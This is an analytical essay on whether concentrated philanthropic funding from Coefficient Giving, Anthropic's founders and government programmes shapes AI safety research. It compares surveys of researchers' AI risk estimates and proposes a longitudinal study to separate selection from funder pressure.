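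A company job also replaces dependence on a funder with dependence on an employer. An engineer who moves from a nonprofit to an AI company can speak more freely about Coefficient, but may find it harder to publish a damaging result about the company's model. If many critics of the companies take such jobs, fewer independent critics remain, even if no one loses a grant.

Governments also employ and fund researchers, but on a smaller scale. Berger told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that the American, British and other government institutes had struggled to keep staff, and that organisations like Redwood clearly would not exist without philanthropy. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs a grant programme, the Alignment Project, and its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts the programme's total funding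 at £27 million. If the first 60 projects shared all of it equally, each would get £450,000, which could support a small team for a few years but not an organisation of Redwood's size.

The programme is not purely a government alternative either, because OpenAI commits $7.5 million to it in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. A researcher who wants to avoid philanthropists may therefore receive some money from a company whose systems they study. Having a government body between the company and the researcher gives some protection, because OpenAI does not decide alone who gets the next grant.

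### What a long grant can change

A large grant can reduce pressure even when it comes from a dominant funder, as Coefficient's $160 million for Resolution may do. According to Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is a base amount, and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs. Neither condition rewards a particular scientific conclusion. Resolution also says it will use the money either to make progress on alignment or to find evidence of why alignment is hard, so a discouraging result would still fulfil its stated aim.

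Resolution has secured $108 million, so its researchers should have little reason to worry that they will lose their salaries over one unwelcome paper. Coefficient is its only funder at the start, and Resolution hopes to raise larger sums from several sources once it can show success. Researchers will have more reason to worry as the $108 million runs down, because the next grant will matter more and a staff that has grown to fit a $160 million budget will be expensive to keep.

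The grant does less to keep the choice of grantees from tilting research. Resolution's leaders believe superintelligence may arrive in the next few years, which is close to the view of the Coefficient staff who are now planning for short timelines. The two sides went from a first conversation to a confirmed grant in six weeks. Moving that fast helps if both groups are right about timelines, but it leaves little time to hear from people who disagree. Part of the base funding will also pay for grants to outside researchers. They will have a new place to apply and new people judging their proposals, but the money will still come from Coefficient.

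### The money from Anthropic

The AI company Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their shares, which Pollard puts at $112 billion at the listing price. Anthropic plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the same valuation, into a public benefit fund. It also matches employees' gifts of shares. In *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, Olson (2026) expects the Anthropic and OpenAI listings to create the world's largest charitable organisations.

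If the founders spent a tenth of the $112 billion they have pledged each year and 5% of that went to AI safety, the field would gain $560 million a year, about as much as all the funders in the digest gave in 2025. The amount could easily be much larger or smaller. In early 2026, when Anthropic was worth $380 billion, the same pledges were worth about $38 billion. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and some donors will prefer to fund malaria nets or political campaigns.

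The new donors could loosen Coefficient's hold on the field or tighten it, depending on who decides where their money goes. Coefficient already directs money for donors other than Good Ventures, who provided more than $200 million of the over $1 billion it moved in 2025 across all causes. If Anthropic's founders gave through Coefficient, its grantees would have more donors, but the same programme officers would decide on their renewals. Berger told Smith that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", and Pollard quotes him as saying he doesn't expect it to play an overwhelmingly dominant role.

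Many of the people involved have known one another for years. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, was one of the advisers who reviewed MIRI's research for Open Philanthropy in 2016. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy then, now works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, one of its co-founders. Transformer warns of groupthink if Anthropic's employees give billions to nonprofits whose staff already share their worldview. The article also names Coefficient's influence on the research agenda as part of the problem. Coefficient is Transformer's main funder, so at least one grantee felt able to criticize its funder in public.

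Some of those nonprofits may also have to judge Anthropic. Anthropic's safety policy calls for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company, but Karnofsky has noted that its employees could become major donors to the kinds of nonprofits that might do the reviewing. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives, or people it works with directly on major risk decisions. Epoch accepts money from large AI companies. FAR.AI, MIRI and the Center for AI Safety had no published policy on gifts from these companies' employees.

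A group that wants to halt AI development is unlikely to attract much of this money. Holly Elmore, who runs the protest group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund it "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Transformer's report of the accusation includes no evidence for that motive. Grantmakers might instead reject a protest group because they dislike its tactics or think a pause would backfire. For selection by exit, the reason matters less than whether someone else will fund the group. If neither Coefficient nor Anthropic's employees will fund people who want a pause, those people need small donors or another wealthy patron to stay in the field.

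### Many donors, few judges

Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that 30 to 60 people worldwide do this work. If they directed the $1.78 billion expected for 2026, each would be responsible for $30 million to $60 million. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment appeal for Coefficient's AI teams, describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to spend tens of billions of dollars over several years, most of which must pass through very few advisers. A recruiter has reason to stress a shortage, but Hazell's estimate supports the claim.

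Few people make these decisions, and many of them come from the same movement, so an applicant can get fewer independent opinions than there are donors. But grantmakers with similar careers do sometimes disagree, so the funders probably belong somewhere in the middle of the earlier table, where having more places to apply helps a dissenter, but less than the number of funders suggests.

Funders whose opinions are independent can still lose their money at the same time. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years, and suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are also heavily exposed to AI. One commenter reported an estimate of 10% from Anthropic's model Claude and thought it too low. If three funders each had an independent 10% chance of losing their money, the chance of all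 three losing it would be 0.1%, but it could be as high as 10% if their fortunes all depended on the same AI companies.

Such a crash would differ from FTX's because grantees could keep what they had received. Jeff Kaufman, who works in biosecurity, told Transformer that nobody would claw back gifts of legitimately earned shares if the AI industry collapsed. But grantees might find every likely replacement funder short of money in the same year. Another commenter on Chen's questions suggested that this might not matter much, because AI safety funding would be less valuable in a world where AI had stalled. Even so, researchers who had predicted the stall could lose their jobs just as the evidence came in.

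The best-documented case of a funder with a financial stake in AI companies is Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic who also served as a nonvoting observer on its board. According to Pollard, a spokesperson told the *New York Times* that he and Tuna had moved their stake to an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025 so that they wouldn't profit personally. The public evidence doesn't show which nonprofit holds the shares, or whether it is Good Ventures. That nonprofit will have more to give away if the value of Anthropic's shares rises.

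Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires grant investigators to list close relationships and financial interests at least once a year, and the legal team can remove them from an investigation. The published summary doesn't cover the investments of the donors whose money the investigators direct. Coefficient has also promised future shares from its AI and biosecurity investments to a malaria charity, according to Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). Gains on those shares would pay for mosquito nets instead of enlarging the AI safety budget.

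Financial interest is easy to confuse with belief. Jacobine (2026), in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, quotes Moskovitz telling the *New York Times* that he and Tuna invested "to promote safety". Someone who believes a careful company should lead the field may judge Anthropic kindly without owning shares, and a shareholder may do the same to protect an investment. The two motives diverge when a grantee argues that all the leading companies, including Anthropic, should stop. Stopping would be bad for the shares, but the argument might appeal to a donor who fears AI is moving too fast, as Moskovitz has said he does. His gift to MIRI, which campaigns against the race to build superintelligence, went against any interest he had in Anthropic's share price.

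## Whether funded researchers differ from others, and since when

In surveys from 2021 to 2023, AI safety researchers' median estimate of catastrophic risk was two to six times as high as that of AI researchers in general. But the published results don't separate people by who funds them, and many AI safety researchers work for companies or universities. The surveys therefore don't compare grantees with other researchers.

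### AI researchers in general

AI Impacts, a small research group, has surveyed people who publish AI papers since 2016. For the 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), it tried to contact everyone who had published the year before at six leading conferences and journals. It reached 18,459 working addresses, offered each person $50, and received 2,778 responses (15%). About half of the respondents estimated the chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Their median estimate was 5% and their mean was 16.2%.

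Another randomly chosen group estimated the chance of the same outcome happening because humans could not control AI. Their median was 10%, even though loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction and so can't be more likely than all the ways combined. The 2022 survey produced the same two medians. If a change of wording can double the median, a gap of a few points between surveys that ask different questions means little.

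The low response rate matters because worried people may be more likely to reply. But according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Researchers who put the risk at 10% or more made up 47% of those who answered the general question about extinction. Even if they were twice as likely to respond as the rest, they would be about 31% of all the researchers invited.

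The 5% median doesn't seem to come from AI safety researchers who were eager to take part. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%. Only about 10% of respondents called the subject a particular interest.

Open Philanthropy recommended $345,000 for the 2023 survey, according to Good Ventures' *AI Impacts — Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. In response to suspicions of bias, AI Impacts says that money for such work has been easy to find, and that much of the survey budget went to paying respondents to raise the response rate. Paying respondents does make the result harder to distort, but easily available funding is less reassuring if most of it comes from a few donors with similar views.

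AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 it still described the results as "coming soon". More recent figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which has also received large grants from Open Philanthropy.

### Forecasters and expert panels

The institute's existential-risk tournament, held from June to October 2022, brought together experts and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate short-term predictions. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6%, and the median superforecaster at 1%. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in the final version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025) that the medians for extinction caused by AI were 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. The participants had spent months trying to persuade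 one another, so people can disagree about AI risk by a factor of about eight even after hearing many of the same arguments.

The Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger and found a much larger gap. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and people in the wider effective altruism community had suggested the concerned experts. This was a sensible way to find people for a debate, but it means we can't infer a typical AI safety researcher's view from the 20%.

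The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a standing panel of more than 300 experts, including AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry. Open Philanthropy recommended $1,071,000 over two years for what appears to be this panel. In May and June 2026, its members estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI would cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of humanity within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a median estimate of 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. These are the newest figures from a broad group of experts, but they don't measure the risk of extinction or AI takeover, because a catastrophe on that scale could fall well short of extinction and AI systems could take power from humans without killing anyone.

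### AI safety researchers

Two 2021 surveys of AI safety researchers produced different risk estimates. In one, a MIRI employee asked people at AI safety groups and leading AI companies how likely it was that AI systems pursuing unintended goals would make the future drastically worse. The median of the 44 answers was 30%. In the other, 75 people from an overlapping set of organisations estimated the chance of any existential catastrophe due to AI, meaning one that destroys humanity or most of its long-term potential. Their median was 10%, even though the question also covered deliberate misuse.

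Part of the difference may come from who replied. Five of the 27 people who named an employer in the smaller survey worked at MIRI, compared with one of 43 in the larger. The larger survey also offered fourteen answer options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low figures seem more normal.

In February 2026 the Centre for Effective Altruism, which has received money from Open Philanthropy, surveyed people it had invited to a summit on existential risk. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. The question covered every cause, not just AI. If respondents attributed two-thirds of that risk to AI, as the median expert on the institute's panel did for catastrophes in a world of rapid progress, the figure for AI alone would be about 17%.

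| Who answered | Year | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Authors of AI papers | 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment caused by AI | 5% |
| Standing panel of experts | 2026 | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
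| 75 AI safety and policy researchers | 2021 | Existential catastrophe due to AI | 10% |
| 44 AI safety researchers | 2021 | Drastic loss of future value from AI with unintended goals | 30% |
| 59 people at the summit | 2026 | Extinction or disempowerment from any cause by 2100 | 25% |

The summit figure may lean towards the views of one influential part of the field. One commenter objected that the organisers had mostly invited people from one cluster of opinion, then shown them essays by its leading members before asking for their views. An organiser replied that many had probably answered before reading the essays. Another commenter listed five other clusters, including those around MIRI, PauseAI and academic machine learning. An attendee thought about half of these five were "decently" represented.

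### Reasons for the gap that don't involve grants

People interested in a subject can give different estimates from others even without a funder's influence. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk. Before the event, the audience's median answer was in the 40–60% range. The question was adapted from one on which AI researchers had given a median of 5%. Changes in wording and two years of AI progress may explain some of this difference. But the audience presumably came because they were interested, not because of a grant, and their estimates were further from the AI researchers' than the summit attendees' estimates were.

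Knowledge of AI safety may also explain some of the gap in concern between funded researchers and others. According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), the AI experts who knew least about the field's main ideas were also the least concerned. The arguments may have persuaded those who studied them, or worried people may have been more likely to study them. Similarly, in AI Impacts' data, respondents who had thought more about the risks seemed to give higher estimates of them. Most researchers who publish ordinary AI papers probably have no AI safety grant, so some of the gap would exist without cause funders. Grants may still widen it by paying for the time people spend learning the arguments.

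The smaller 2021 survey allows a rough comparison by employer. The median estimate was 26% among respondents at OpenAI and also 26% among all respondents who named an employer other than MIRI. If pressure from cause funders explained the high estimates, company employees should have given lower ones, unless company pay pushed their estimates up too. But there were few respondents, and the second group included the OpenAI staff.

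People who discussed that survey also wondered whether researchers give lower figures in public. One recalled answering 65% in an earlier survey, which they thought was anonymous, and feeling odd because they expected reputable effective altruists to say 10%. They had also noticed that they gave more cautious estimates of how soon powerful AI would arrive when talking to people they thought might be put off. This is evidence of social pressure to sound less alarmed, though not from a funder. Other surveys don't clearly support the idea that researchers give lower figures in public, because three earlier anonymous surveys also produced lower estimates than the one with the 30% median.

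### Records from before and after grants

One of those earlier surveys took place at a conference in 2008, seven years before Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety. It is weak evidence that researchers became more worried after the funding began, because it covered only extinction caused by superintelligent AI by 2100, and both the people in the field and AI itself had changed by 2021.

The years since 2021 provide a slightly better test because funding grew quickly. If pressure to sound alarmed had grown with it, estimates within the field should have risen. The 2026 median of 25% lies between the two medians from 2021, so there is no clear sign of a rise, but the samples differ too much to rule out a modest one.

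Individual records would be more useful, but researchers rarely publish a figure both before and after a grant. Three organisations come closest.

MIRI was already unusually worried in 2016, and Open Philanthropy's staff listed this among its strengths before making their first general grant. By the 2021 survey, MIRI had received about $14.6 million. Its five respondents gave a median estimate of 70%, far above the 10% that well-placed people accepted as a rough summary of the funder's outlook. No comparable figure exists for 2016, so the views of MIRI's staff may have changed somewhat. But their worry predated the money, which points to selection, and their views did not end up near the funder's.

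AI Impacts received $32,000 from Open Philanthropy in 2016 and about $1.3 million in three grants in 2022 and 2023. In its 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median probability respondents gave to extremely bad outcomes was 5%. The share who gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023. An organisation bending its results to please a worried funder would probably have reported higher figures. However, AI Impacts kept its questions almost identical, which left little room to steer the answers, and the respondents' opinions don't show whether its own staff changed their minds.

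Epoch AI moved away from concern about AI risk while it was receiving grants. Open Philanthropy supported it from June 2022 with general grants, including $1.96 million and $6.9 million. Jaime Sevilla, who co-founded and leads Epoch, wrote in 2025 that he had started it to gather evidence about AI and its risks, and had "become more skeptical of AI Risk" as he learned more. He was recalling his earlier view, so this is weaker evidence than if he had recorded an estimate of the risk at both times. Still, a funder worried about AI had no obvious reason to reward the change.

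Timelines need a different baseline from risk estimates because almost everyone's timelines were shortening. In Grace and colleagues' surveys, AI researchers' forecast for when machines could outperform humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 in little more than a year. Between 2023 and 2025, the median date for general AI on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, moved from 2039 to 2031. Between 2020 and 2022, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy moved her median for transformative AI from about 2050 to 2040. A grantee who brought their forecast forward by ten years during this period would have moved closer to the funder, but the change could have come from watching AI improve.

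More recently, the Forecasting Research Institute has followed the same people. Its panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where 8 means a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. In the nine months to spring 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The superforecasters' average rose nearly twice as much as the experts', so expectations were rising well beyond the AI field. The public's average rose by only 0.07, so it is a poor guide to how closely informed people were following events.

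AI researchers' median risk estimate stayed at 5% in 2022 and 2023, even as their timelines shortened by 13 years. A grantee whose estimate rose from 5% to 20% that year would have been moving away from AI researchers as a whole. If similar people without grants had not also moved, that would suggest pressure from the funder, but the grantee could equally have learned something.

### The Epoch researchers who founded Mechanize

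In April 2025 three Epoch researchers, Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, left to found Mechanize. The company builds tests, training data and simulated workplaces, and aims to automate the whole economy. According to Fortune, it estimates its potential market at about $60 trillion a year, the total of the world's wages. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US called Besiroglu, who had co-founded Epoch, a "traitor".

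Several effective altruists said the move shouldn't have surprised anyone. One believed that all three founders had doubted the usual arguments about AI risk for some time, and another said Barnett had been very open about his doubts. If so, they expressed their doubts while Open Philanthropy was paying much of Epoch's budget. Epoch had not chosen all its staff for agreeing with the funder, and these three evidently didn't think they had to pretend to agree.

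But three people leaving to start a company doesn't show how common such freedom is, because nobody can count the researchers who had similar doubts and kept quiet. The founders could also attract investors, so they had less to fear from losing a grant than most researchers do. They are still subject to financial influence, because their company will earn more if people welcome rapid automation.

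The reaction could have made other grantees more cautious. One commenter asked whether an organisation whose views change should offer to return unspent money to donors who had supported its earlier views. Epoch was raising money in February 2023 for a budget that ran to September 2025, so its leader could change his mind while it was still spending money raised earlier. Donors have a reasonable interest in how recipients use their gifts, but if researchers had to return a grant whenever the evidence changed their minds, changing their minds would become very expensive. Others discussed whether organisations should hire people whose values matched their own more closely, which would reduce such departures through stricter selection.

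Coefficient Giving renewed Epoch's funding with $68 million after Sevilla had publicly said that, on balance, he favoured faster AI development. This is good evidence that Coefficient will pay for useful data from people who disagree with it about how dangerous AI is.

The departure is also an example of selection by exit. A later survey of AI safety organisations would no longer include the three founders, so its average risk estimate could rise even if nobody had changed their mind.

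### A study that could separate selection from pressure

No published survey separates selection from pressure. A better study would ask AI researchers for their risk estimates before they apply for AI safety funding and every year afterwards. It would record who received a grant, who paid for it, and who left the field. If future grantees were already more worried, and their estimates then changed in the same way as those of similar researchers without grants, selection would explain the gap between the groups. If the two groups started out alike and only the grantees moved towards the funder's view, that would suggest pressure.

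To account for what grantees learn from their research, the study should include people who did similar research with university or government funding, and test how well everyone understood the main arguments.

AI Impacts can already reach enough people for the study. By the earlier calculation, the study would need about 63 new grantees and as many comparable researchers. If half of the grantees answered again, it would have to start with 126. That is about 4.5% of the 2,778 people who responded in 2023, and probably fewer than that would win AI safety grants within a few years. The study could make up the shortfall by also recruiting students and applicants to training programmes, provided it asked for their estimates before they applied.

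Respondents would have to consent to having their answers linked to grant records. They would be more likely to answer honestly if the links were held by a university or statistics office that neither makes nor depends on AI safety grants. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has paid for much of the existing survey work on AI risk, and a grantee may hesitate to disagree with Coefficient in a survey it funded.
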